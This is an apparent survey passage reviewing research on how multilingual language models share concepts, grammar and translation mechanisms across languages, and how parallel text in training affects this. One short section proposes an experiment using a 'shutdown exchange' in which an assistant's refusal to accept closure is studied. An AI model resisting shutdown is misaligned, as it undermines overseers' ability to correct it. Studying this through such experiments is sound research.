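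If concept and language are independent, the vector for a concept in language $i$ is a sum of two parts, $c + l_i$. Averaging over $k$ languages gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c+l_i)=c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}l_i$$

If languages share the concept $c$, averaging their representations preserves it and mixes only the language-specific parts. If each language instead has its own version of the concept, the average is a mixture that should be harder to translate.

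When the patch started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, a vector from a single language made the model give the source concept in Chinese with high probability, and the average across languages raised that probability further. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not raise it, so the improvement depends on varying the languages, not just on having more examples. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama 2 70B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B.

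The test is strong evidence that later layers can use concepts from several languages interchangeably, but it doesn't prove that the vectors themselves are similar. Suppose German activity for BOOK is $(1,0)$, Spanish activity is $(0,1)$, and the next layer adds the two entries. The result is 1 for either language and also 1 for their average, $(0.5,0.5)$, even though the two vectors share no nonzero entry. Training on German would then change only the weight on the first entry, which Spanish doesn't use. Wu and colleagues' finding that translated sentences have similar activity in a model's own coordinates makes such a case less likely.

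Dumas and colleagues also put the averaged vectors into prompts that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or closer. The vectors worked whether they came from translation prompts or definition prompts, so they aren't just intermediate steps in translating.

However, these experiments only move the meanings of individual words, most of which name things that can be drawn. Translation alignment predicts that this is possible. A model could treat "book" and its equivalents identically without being able to recognise a theme in a story. The researchers also note that they did not study words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

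### When shared concepts appear in training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (*When Meanings Meet*, 2026) repeated this kind of patching on 26 checkpoints, or versions saved during training, of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns, including abstract and rare ones, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole expected word. Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of the word's first token, which "organ" and "organizer" can share.

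For the target pair French to English, the average covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. For most language pairs, the patched translations were about as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, or more accurate, throughout training. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens, a little over 1 per cent.

The comparison suggests that shared concepts developed together with the ability to translate, without a long earlier stage in which each language had its own concepts. It doesn't mean that the model already had fully formed shared concepts at the earliest checkpoints. Much of the output at that stage was gibberish, and patched accuracy can match ordinary accuracy when both are low.

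Another comparison supports this, using concept vectors from prompts in which the model only copied an English word. If concepts had formed first in English and spread to other languages later, these vectors should have worked much better early in training than the averages that excluded English. They had only a small early advantage when the output was English, and did no better than the averages, and sometimes worse, when it was Chinese or Russian. Riemenschneider and Frank's observation that neurons shift from language-specific to shared during pretraining could still hold, because common nouns may become shared before most other things do.

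Patching improved accuracy most when the output language was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian, which is also their order by share of the training data. Körner and colleagues suggest that a model can have a usable shared concept but express it poorly in a language with less training text. If so, an English text could change that shared concept and have little visible effect on the model's answers in such a language.

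#### Better answers for other reasons

Native speakers then read the patched outputs, and some of the apparent gains turned out to have little to do with better translation. For example, the French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without patching, the model answered "avocado" where the word list expected "attorney", and patching changed the answer to "attorney". Most languages use unrelated words for the two meanings, so averaging over many languages removes the ambiguity.

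Patching also reduced copying. When translating from French into English, the model left "tour" unchanged, but after patching it gave the correct "tower". The patch probably removes the spelling that made the model likely to copy the word.

Patching didn't always improve the translation. For the Spanish "mañana", it changed the answer from "morning" to "tomorrow", and both are correct. For the rarest French and Spanish words, it produced more errors than it removed.

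These findings are probably relevant to the gain from averaging that Dumas and colleagues reported, although Körner and colleagues studied a different model and different words. Averaging may select the meaning the languages share rather than improve the representation of the concept itself. That weakens the claim that shared representations translate better, but not the claim that they exist, since an average could hardly pick out a common meaning if the languages' vectors were unrelated.

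The early timing may also depend on the training mix. Körner and colleagues ran fewer tests on two larger models. Apertus 8B, whose training data cover 1,811 languages, already passed at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B was trained on a corpus meant to be English, with other languages probably included by accident, and its patched accuracy kept rising during training. EuroLLM's data included translations from the start, so its checkpoints can't show whether shared concepts would have formed without them.

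### Grammatical properties

A property such as plural number is not tied to any particular word. English marks it differently in "men" and "parents", and other languages have their own endings. A feature that controls number in several languages would therefore have to do more than match words with their translations.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and in Aya-23-8B. They used sentences in 23 languages that linguists had annotated for grammar. For each grammatical property and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the property from the model's middle-layer activity, then found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that affected the classifier most.

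Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the 32 for all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the Llama classifiers' average accuracy to 61 per cent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small number of very multilingual features accounted for most of the drop.

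However, the researchers added the classifiers themselves, so the classifiers' failure shows that those features contained the information, not that the model used them. In a more telling experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues tried to change the tense (for example, from present to past), number or gender of the model's translations between English, French, German and Turkish by holding a single feature at a multiple of its highest observed value. This often worked, and it rarely altered the other properties. The classifiers judged each finished translation in a fresh run without the intervention, so the change had to show up in the text.

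For some properties, changing one feature was often not enough. The researchers chose each feature by hand and had to tune its strength for particular properties and languages. Some outputs became nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote. A model can thus encode a property in the same way in two languages without the shared feature controlling its output in both.

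These results need not conflict with the finding by Harrasse and colleagues that circuits for articles and similar words stay mostly language-specific. A model could share the information that a subject is plural and still need separate French and German circuits to choose the right article.

### Syntax in fifteen languages

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) searched for a single direction in the model's activity that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then tested it in other languages without further training. They avoided sparse autoencoders because these tools can find features that seem interpretable even in untrained networks, and give different features from one training run to the next.

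They studied three constructions:

- Number agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".
- Gender agreement between a name and a later pronoun, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she".
- Filler-gap sentences. "I know that she saw" still needs an object, but "I know what she saw" can end there, because "what" already supplies one.

The method starts from a pair of sentences that differ only in the property of interest. Let $b$ be the model's activity on the first sentence at some position and layer, and $s$ its activity on the second. For a direction $a$ of length 1, the altered activity is

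$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

The formula replaces the component of $b$ along $a$ with that of $s$ and leaves the rest of $b$ unchanged. Training adjusts $a$ until this swap makes the model continue the first sentence as if it were the second, with "are" instead of "is". If the direction learned from English also changes the model's Italian continuation from "è" to "sono", the model uses the same direction for number in both languages.

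Across all three constructions and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, the directions had significantly more effect in other languages than the controls did. One control tested whether a direction learned for agreement could also shift the balance between arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "run". Another applied the direction to a different construction. The directions still had less effect in other languages than in the language they came from.

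#### Could this still be translation?

Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that, because the sentences in different languages were close counterparts, a direction might rely on matching words without representing any grammar. One direction has only a single value at each position, so it can't encode a separate translation for every noun, but it could still encode the link between "is" and its equivalents in other languages.

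To test this, the researchers replaced the verbs with others, such as "has" and "have". For number agreement, the directions still transferred to other languages significantly better than to the controls, which is good evidence for a shared representation of number rather than translation. The evidence is much weaker for the filler-gap sentences, where the difference from arbitrary words was mostly not significant, and for pronouns, for which the researchers had no suitable replacement.

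They also argue, less convincingly, that transfer would not follow grammatical similarity if the directions only captured translations. Their own correlations show that languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and tokens, and a model may align the words of such languages better. But shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

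#### Similar languages and amounts of data

In every construction and at every position tested, transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax. Language families alone did not explain the pattern well. Model size had no significant effect of its own, but similarity mattered slightly more in larger models at some positions in the two agreement constructions.

Some languages acted as hubs, meaning that their directions worked well in other languages and vice versa. Boguraev and colleagues compared each language's hub score with its average similarity to the others and with its number of documents in mC4, a web collection that supplied much of the training data. They could do this only for mGPT, the only one of the four models with open data. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

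| | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub score and similarity to other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hub score and amount of text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Similarity to many other languages was a better predictor of whether a language was a hub than the amount of training text in that language, though only slightly better for gender agreement. Each comparison covers only 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call the results suggestive. If influence from training data follows the same pattern, an Italian text should improve the model's Romanian syntax more than its Korean syntax, even if the model trained on as much Korean as Romanian.

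### Translation as an operation

A function vector is a summary of a task computed from a model's activity, and it can make the model perform the task without examples. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) asked whether a vector for translating from English into one language would also help with translating into others.

They built the vectors from attention heads, the units in each attention layer that move information between tokens. They recorded each head's average output on prompts that paired English words with, for example, their French translations. They then shuffled the French words so that the examples no longer showed how to translate. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced each head's output with its recorded average and measured how much this restored the probability of the right translation. The function vector is the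 sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads.

The researchers made separate vectors for French, German and Spanish and added each to the activity of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters as the models processed an English word without any examples. Correct translations then ranked higher in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. Of the top ten attention heads for each translation direction, eight were the same in every direction in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya.

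Removing the vector's direction from the models' activity lowered the rank of correct translations, again in several languages, but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two percentage points. The models therefore seem to use this direction mainly for translation.

A higher rank doesn't mean the model will produce the correct translation, though. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word can rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place and still have almost no chance of appearing. The gains in probability were also sometimes very uneven across languages. For the English word "password", one intervention on Llama-3.2-3B raised the probability of the Spanish translation by 0.214, the Chinese one by 0.005 and the Czech one by 0.004.

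The vector seems to encode an operation like "express this in another language", with the choice of language partly left open. The operation also applies to words that weren't among the examples. But every input word was English, so the experiment doesn't show that the operation works from other languages. The experiment also concerns translation itself, so it provides less evidence about abstraction than the swap from antonyms to synonyms does.

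The result fits one finding about training data. Grosse and colleagues found that English sentences about a singer, each followed by its Mandarin translation, influenced the translation of a paragraph about a dog. If translation into different languages uses many of the same heads, English text paired with French might also influence translation into Mandarin.

### Moving a theme

None of these interventions moved a theme between languages. The closest equivalent for the shutdown exchange would use two English versions of the lighthouse story, one in which the keeper begs to stay and one in which he accepts the closure. Researchers could then add the difference in the model's activity between the two versions to its activity on the Korean exchange, just before the assistant replies. If the model represents the plea independently of its setting, the Korean refusal should become more probable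 than a Korean acceptance in similar words.

A general tendency to refuse would give the same result, so the experiment would need a control, such as a story in which the keeper turns down a dinner invitation. An effect from a change at normal strength would also be better evidence of how the model ordinarily answers than one that appears only at six times that strength.

Even a clear success would show how the finished model works, not how its training texts shaped it. Training changes the weights, and an English text changes a Korean answer only if the two languages produce similar error signals as well as similar activity. The synonym experiment suggests a prediction that researchers could test by training a model. If English and Chinese use the same component to find synonyms, training on English synonyms should improve the model's Chinese ones, including for words whose English equivalents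 never appeared in the training examples.

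## Training with and without translated text

Models trained on almost no text alongside its translation still develop similar representations for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. But they translate much worse than models trained with such text, and match individual words less reliably. Researchers found this by training models from scratch and controlling the data for each one, which is the most direct way to test whether alignment comes from translations in the training data.

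### Shared tokens and shared layers

The first experiments of this kind examined the role of shared tokens. Multilingual BERT, an encoder, was trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, with no translations deliberately included. After fine-tuning on English examples of a task, it could often do the same task in other languages. One explanation was that tokens common to several languages pulled the rest of the vocabulary into a shared space. However, *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) found that the model's scores on recognising names barely changed over a wide range of token overlap. The scores were still between 40 and 70 per cent for languages with almost no tokens in common.

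K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed all shared tokens by adding a large constant to the code number of every character in English Wikipedia. In the resulting "Fake-English", words kept their order and frequency but shared no characters with any other language. The researchers trained a model on each pair of languages, fine-tuned it in English or Fake-English to judge how one sentence relates to another, and tested it on the same task in the second language, where guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

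| Second language | Accuracy with English | Accuracy with Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% |

The cipher also breaks the links that mixed-language text would provide, because an English phrase quoted in a Hindi article stays in ordinary letters and no longer matches anything in Fake-English. The model could therefore hardly have learned from mixed passages which words correspond, yet accuracy in Hindi fell by only half a point.

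Word order and context mattered far more. When K and colleagues scrambled the words within sentences during pretraining, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6 to 43.1 per cent. When they replaced the second language's sentences with random words drawn at their usual frequencies, it fell to about chance. The model seems to have matched the languages using the contexts in which words appear, which it could still do if it never saw "shut down" beside its Korean counterpart.

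Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, compared the effects of sharing tokens and sharing parameters across languages. Removing the shared tokens lowered average accuracy on the same task by about one point. Giving each language its own embeddings and first six of eight layers lowered accuracy in Chinese from 68.3 to 34.4 per cent. Accuracy in Chinese was 63.1 per cent when only the first three layers had separate weights.

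They suggest that a model aligns languages to save capacity, since one representation for two equivalent texts takes up less room than two. Leino and Tiedemann also mention this explanation. If saving capacity were the main reason, larger models should share less between languages because they have more room. Specht and colleagues measured such a decline among Qwen models, but Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in the larger of two Claude models.

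The role of shared tokens remains disputed. In *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2023), Philippy, Guo and Haddadan list several studies in which token overlap correlates with better transfer and several in which it doesn't. Languages that share many tokens are often related in other ways, so a correlation across natural languages is weaker evidence than a cipher experiment.

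### From no parallel text to 5 per cent

Leino and Tiedemann varied the amount of parallel text. They trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, about 80 per cent English and 20 per cent Finnish. Translated sentence pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 per cent of the tokens. They put the pairs into 60 different formats, such as an instruction to translate followed by the answer. They also kept English, Finnish and paired text in separate training sequences, so that unrelated English and Finnish passages would not end up side by side.

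They compared the languages using a form of canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the numbers in the English vectors and another of those in the Finnish vectors that rise and fall together across many translation pairs. It then finds more such pairs of sums and averages their correlations, giving more weight to those that account for more of the representation. Across 20,000 sentence pairs, the score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, far above the scores for shuffled pairs and for an untrained model. The amount of parallel text made no visible difference.

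This result shows that the models encode much of the same information about both sentences. But influence depends on how similar the vectors are in the model's own coordinates. The score is weak evidence of that similarity, because rotating or stretching the Finnish vectors wouldn't change it.

The researchers also examined individual neurons, which are part of the model's own coordinates. They tested how well each neuron's average activity on a sentence predicted the sentence's language. A score of 1 means perfect separation of the languages, and about 0.5 is no better than chance. In layers 14 and 15 of 24, close to 60 per cent of neurons scored 0.55 or less for both languages, again with no clear difference between the models. However, a neuron that is equally active in both languages can score near 0.5 even if it doesn't respond to the same content in each.

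The model without parallel text had somewhat more language-specific neurons:

| Parallel text | Neurons specific to Finnish | Neurons specific to English |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,666 | 3,448 |
| 1% | 4,485 | 3,208 |
| 2% | 4,538 | 3,165 |
| 5% | 4,531 | 3,201 |

These counts include neurons that score at least 0.75. The difference is between 3 and 8 per cent, and increasing the parallel text from 1 to 5 per cent did not widen it. There was only one model at each level, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap. The number of language-specific neurons also rose during most of training in all four models, so Leino and Tiedemann doubt that it is a good measure of alignment.

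In another test, the researchers added a "Finnish" direction to the models' activity while the models continued English stories. All four switched to fluent Finnish and stayed loosely connected to the story. A language model rated the coherence of these continuations on a scale of 1 to 4. The model trained without parallel text averaged 2.32, the model with 1 per cent parallel text averaged 2.23, and the model with 5 per cent averaged 2.46.

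Parallel text may have made more difference early in training. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, the model trained with 5 per cent parallel text lost the least coherence when switched to Finnish, and the model trained with none lost the most. Parallel text might therefore speed up alignment without changing the final degree of alignment. The other measures did not show this early difference, so the result is tentative.

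#### A gap before any training

Cosine similarity was a less reliable measure. In the middle layers of the trained models, English and Finnish translations had highly similar vectors, but so did random pairs of sentences. Translations scored higher than random pairs, but Leino and Tiedemann also found a clear gap in the untrained model, so the gap alone is not good evidence of shared meaning.

An untrained model has learned nothing about meaning, but it already assigns a vector to each token. If an English news sentence and its Finnish translation both contain "Obama" and "2012", they share those vectors, which makes their sentence averages somewhat similar. A random Finnish sentence usually contains neither token, so subtracting the similarity of random pairs, as Wu, Yu and colleagues did for English and Chinese, doesn't remove everything that shared tokens contribute. Comparing the remaining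 gap between translated and random pairs with the same gap in an untrained model would help, although training could also amplify the effect of a shared name.

### Removing mixed-language documents

Leino and Tiedemann controlled the translations they added, but ordinary web text already contains some. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They paired English with French, German and Spanish, using 60 billion tokens of web text per language. A language classifier flagged documents that seemed to mix languages, about 5 per cent of the total. A larger language model then checked the flagged documents, leaving about 2 per cent of the total.

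Of these documents, 14 per cent contained translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages, dictionary pages and holiday rentals. Another 72 per cent contained code-switching, for instance on forums and shopping sites. In the remaining 14 per cent, the passages in different languages were unrelated, as when a French message about a video player appeared at the end of an English article.

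For each of three language pairs, the researchers trained four models, each with 1.35 billion parameters. They trained one on the full data, one on the data without mixed-language documents, and the other two on that reduced data with either the parallel or the code-switching documents restored. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's short word sequences match those of a reference translation.

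| Training data | Average BLEU reported |
|---|---|
| Full web data | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Parallel documents restored | 20.2 |
| Code-switching documents restored | 12.4 |

Parallel documents made up roughly 0.3 per cent of the data but restored most of the lost performance. Averaging the scores listed for the six translation directions gives slightly higher values for the last three rows (10.3, 21.2 and 13.8), but the order is the same.

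The average understates the effect of code-switching in some languages. Code-switching raised BLEU from 8.3 to 16.0 for Spanish into English and from 12.1 to 17.4 for English into French. It didn't help with German, where the score for English into German went from 5.0 to 4.6. The French and Spanish documents may have included more phrases with a translation nearby, although Shao and colleagues didn't test this.

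#### Failing to translate at all

Part of the drop in BLEU occurs because the model trained without mixed-language documents often answers in the wrong language, which has little to do with alignment. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English into German, it wrote German only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained on the full data. Most of its other answers repeated the English. In parallel documents, a sentence in one language is followed by the same sentence in another, and a model trained on few such examples may not recognise the task. Grosse and colleagues' English-to-Mandarin influence scores also suggested a role for practice in translating.

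But among the answers in German, BLEU was only 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the model with the full data. Shao and colleagues read 100 German answers and found that the model usually preserved who did what but lost details. It omitted "immediately" from a sentence about student grants and changed a man's "kids" to his "family". These errors suggest that the model captured the rough meaning of a sentence without a precise match for each word.

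#### The tasks that hardly changed

Shao and colleagues report much smaller effects on other tasks. In a question-answering test where the passage was in one language and the question and answer were in another, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent. In a second test, where only the question was in a different language, accuracy rose from 21.7 to 23.2 per cent. Only the first test requires the model to answer in a different language from the passage, which may explain why only that score fell.

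The researchers say that scores for understanding and reasoning varied by at most 4 per cent. This is true of the averages for each language but not of every test. Accuracy in recognising French paraphrases fell from 52.6 to 47.9 per cent, while accuracy in identifying what French pronouns refer to rose from 61.5 to 66.3 per cent. The pronoun test has only 83 questions, so the rise amounts to four more correct answers.

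The stability of these scores is weak evidence for transfer between languages, because these tests might not have shown a collapse in transfer. A French question with French examples doesn't require the model to use anything it learned from English, and several scores were close to chance in every condition. The comparison of representations is more informative.

### Matching words and matching sentences

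Lexical alignment means that a model represents a word and its translation similarly, and sentence-level alignment means the same for whole sentences. To measure both, Shao and colleagues checked, for each of 2,000 words and 3,000 sentences, whether the closest vector in the other language belonged to its translation. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

| Layer | Sentences, full data | Sentences, no mixed documents | Words, full data | Words, no mixed documents |
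|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

At layer 12, removing the mixed-language documents lowered the score by about 14 points for words but only about 1 point for sentences. This search avoids one problem with cosine similarity, because a translation has to be closer than every other candidate, even when all the vectors are similar. Shared names and numbers can still help the search find the right sentence. They don't help directly at layer 0, where fewer than 2 per cent of sentences matched, but later layers may give rare names more weight.

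Sentences can match better than words because they contain more clues. A model that confuses "kids" with "family" can still pick out the German version of "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" from 3,000 sentences, most of them on unrelated subjects, but it mistranslates "kids" when tested on that word. Matching sentences is therefore easier than translating words, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

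The results still count against the idea that a model aligns languages mainly by learning from words seen beside their translations. Trained without most of the text that could have provided such pairs, the model still matched more than half of the words at layer 12 and nearly all the sentences. However, matching a sentence with its translation is a different task from recognising its theme.

### The same translations, together or apart

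Translations can also appear in separate documents, where a filter for mixed-language text won't find them. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements using a large collection of English web pages and their machine translations. One model was trained on the pages and translations as independent documents, and another on each page joined to its translation, with either language first. The comparison covered English with French and English with Swahili, using models with 1.3 billion parameters.

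They also switched some models from one arrangement to the other after 100 billion tokens. The table shows the results after 120 billion tokens, with understanding scores averaged over both languages.

| Arrangement | French: understanding | French: BLEU | Swahili: understanding | Swahili: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 47.7% | 19.3 | 49.4% | 9.1 |
| Joined throughout | 46.2% | 14.2 | 48.1% | 12.3 |
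| Joined, then separate | 47.8% | 34.0 | 50.1% | 13.2 |
| Separate, then joined | 47.6% | 22.3 | 50.1% | 1.5 |

Joining the translations did not consistently improve general understanding. Over the full 200 billion tokens, the two French averages never differed by more than 1.64 percentage points. This agrees with the finding that parallel text matters mostly for translation. However, the experiment can't show the effect of removing translations, because every model was trained on the same translated collection.

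BLEU scores were unstable. The French model with joined documents scored 0.24 after 80 billion tokens and 20.7 after 180 billion. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one test of English into French, the model that switched to joined documents scored 9.4 when the labels were "English" and "French", but 40.9 when they were "English phrase" and "French phrase". A low BLEU score can therefore mean that a model failed to recognise the task, even if it has learned enough to translate.

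Huang and colleagues therefore also measured how well the models predicted a fixed passage when given either its translation or an unrelated text. The translation improved predictions more in the models trained on joined documents than in the model trained only on separate ones. Blocking attention to the matching source sentences in the middle layers also worsened predictions more in the models trained on joined documents. Joined documents teach a model to use a translation in its context. This is different from representing the two languages similarly when only one is present, as when an English story influences a Korean reply.

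The models that switched also had a falling learning rate during the last 20 billion tokens, while the rate for the other two models stayed constant. Lowering the rate often improves a model by itself, so it may explain some of their improvement over the other two. It can't explain the difference between the two orders of switching, because both used the same schedule.

A few translations placed beside their originals seem to improve a model's translation more than a great many kept in separate documents, though this rests on a rough comparison of two studies with different data and prompts. On the same English-to-French test, Shao and colleagues' model scored 12.1 when trained without mixed-language documents, and 22.7 with parallel documents restored at less than half a per cent of the data. Huang and colleagues' model, whose data included a translation of every page as a separate document,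 scored about 15 after 120 billion tokens and 17 after 180 billion.

### Copying comes first

These experiments compare models at the end of training or at intervals of billions of tokens. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model every 185 million tokens. They trained it on 37 billion tokens in nine languages, with half the tokens in English and no parallel text deliberately included. They tested it on translating 100 concepts in all 72 directions between these languages, or 7,200 word pairs.

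At first, the model mostly copied either the word it had to translate or one of the examples in the prompt. At the peak, such mistakes made up 56 per cent of its answers. Copying gives the right answer when two languages use the same word, such as "ala", which means "wing" in Spanish and Italian. It also led to errors like translating the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable", which begins with the same letters. The first correct translations between words with no tokens in common appeared after about 11 billion training tokens. By the end, the model got 32 per cent of all pairs right.

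Surface overlap thus helped the model before it could match words that look different. But the early matches may not have been necessary for the later ones, because K and colleagues' Fake-English experiment suggests that a model can align languages without surface overlap.

Körner, Matveev and colleagues also built hybrid models from layers taken at different stages of training. A hybrid with middle layers from about halfway through training and lower and upper layers from the final model reached 90 per cent of the final model's accuracy. The middle layers therefore worked nearly as well as their final versions long before the whole model could translate that accurately. This supports the earlier finding from activation patching that a model can have a usable shared concept before it can express that concept.

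#### Attributing to data and layers at once

The same study combines two kinds of attribution that usually remain separate. Its method, ExPLAIND, follows the change in a prediction's loss over training and divides it among the training texts and the parameters through which they acted. Let $\phi(s,\theta,x,\hat{x})$ be the contribution of text $x$, through parameter $\theta$ at step $s$, to the loss on prediction $\hat{x}$. The total for a set of parameters $\Theta$, texts $X$ and predictions $B$ is

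$$\Psi(s,\Theta,X,B)=\sum_{\hat{x}\in B}\;\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}\phi(s,\theta,x,\hat{x})$$

A negative total means that the texts made the predictions more probable. The researchers computed this total for wrongly copied words and for the correct translations of the same words, then subtracted the second total from the first. The difference shows whether a group of layers was moving towards copying or towards translation.

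The parameters that most promoted copying early in training were in the attention part of layers 0 to 2. Doubling them in the final model nearly tripled its copying. Halving them reduced exact copies from 2,203 to 964 and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. These results confirm that the parameters help control copying.

The role of the training texts is less certain. The researchers wrote short sentences, had them machine-translated, and calculated the effect this parallel text would have had if it had been in the training batches. The model never trained on it, and the researchers caution that ExPLAIND doesn't establish what would happen if the data changed. The analysis therefore shows which layers parallel text would probably affect, but not whether the model learned to translate from translations that happened to be in its training data.

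In a simpler analysis, the researchers counted how often each word and its translation had appeared in the training data, both separately and within 150 characters of each other. These counts explained only 8.7 per cent of the variation in when the model first translated a pair correctly, and appearing together accounted for little more than a third of that. The connection would probably be closer if the model had relied mainly on seeing words beside their translations. However, the model translated 58 per cent of the pairs correctly at some point but often got them wrong again later, so the timing of the first correct translation is a noisy measure.

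### Translations that remain

No experiment on generative models has removed every translation from the data. Leino and Tiedemann took 5 per cent of the training text for each of their four models from a parallel collection, so that the models would differ in pairing but not in subject matter. That share is 10 billion tokens, but the collection contains only about 4.5 billion, so the model with "0 per cent" parallel text was trained on much of the collection more than once, and probably on both halves of many pairs in different places. Its results show that translations needn't be side by side, but they don't show that a model can do without them.

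Shao and colleagues' filter works within documents, so an English news story and its French translation on another page would both remain. Short glosses may also remain, because the classifier judged whole sentences and would normally count an English sentence that explains one French word as English. Körner, Matveev and colleagues searched their own data for matching sentences and found rates from 0.24 per cent for Chinese and Indonesian to 1.61 per cent for English and Spanish. They searched only within short stretches of training, so they would have missed translations further apart.

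Two versions of a story in different languages make those languages easier to match, because the same people and events appear in both. This is true even when the versions are in separate documents, where a model can't learn to use one while predicting the other. Wu, Conneau and colleagues reduced this overlap by keeping English Wikipedia and replacing Wikipedia in the other language with general web text. Average accuracy in judging how sentences relate fell by only 1.4 points. This suggests that matching articles are not essential, although the web text could have contained translations of its own.

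If alignment did depend on separate translations, the model would still have had to learn which passages correspond. That would be harder than learning from labelled pairs, but easier than learning to match "shut down" with its Korean counterpart from unrelated conversations. A stricter experiment would search the entire training set for translations, remove one half of each pair, and take the text in the two languages from different subject areas.

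The choice of languages also limits the conclusion. English, French, German and Spanish are related, share an alphabet and have many similar words. Finnish and Swahili are unrelated to English but also use Latin letters, so names often look the same. The Fake-English experiments with Hindi and Russian partly address this limit, but they used encoders and classification tasks. There is no comparable test for English and Korean in a model that writes text.

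The models are also small, with 1.3 to 1.7 billion parameters. Influence between languages may still be weak at this size, as it was in Grosse and colleagues' smallest model. None of the training experiments measured how individual English texts influence answers in another language. Leino and Tiedemann's four models would be well suited to measuring this. If the same English passages had similar influence on Finnish queries in all four, parallel text would be unnecessary for influence between the languages as well as for similar representations.

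## Teaching in one language and testing in another

Training a model in English to avoid toxic text, or to refuse harmful requests, changes its behaviour in a dozen or more other languages. Facts learned in English carry over to Persian much less well. Researchers found both results by changing a model's training data in one language and measuring its behaviour in another. Influence functions only estimate the effect of such a change.

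Training on the altered data also captures effects that influence scores leave out, such as those that pass through attention or shape representations early in training. But because each comparison needs its own training run, researchers change hundreds or thousands of texts at once and can't tell which ones mattered. Most researchers also start from a model that already handles several languages, so their results show what new text does to such a model but not how it came to connect the languages.

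### Removing facts from the Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use in Persian what it learned from English text. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on 187 billion tokens of English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixing in some English and code so that it would retain what it had already learned.

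A correct answer in Persian can come from the English text, from the Persian text, or from a clue, such as a Persian-sounding name that suggests an Iranian city. The researchers removed information about 500 facts from the Persian text so that the model couldn't learn them there. To keep the model from relying on clues, they offered four wrong answers that were close to the right one. For a capital city, these included other large cities in the same country and the capitals of neighbouring countries. They put each of the five candidates into Persian sentences and counted the most probable one as the model's answer, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

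The transfer rate in the table is the model's accuracy in Persian on the facts that it got right in English.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian | Transfer rate | Accuracy on facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original English model) | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without some random sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
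| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject named only in neutral sentences | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

When the Persian text never named the subject, the transfer rate was 39.9 per cent, about 12 points higher than for a model that had learned no Persian. Overall accuracy in Persian rose from 26.0 to 32.4 per cent, or 32 more facts out of 500. The loss of training text doesn't explain the low figures, because removing a similar amount at random, while keeping every sentence that named a subject or an answer, made almost no difference.

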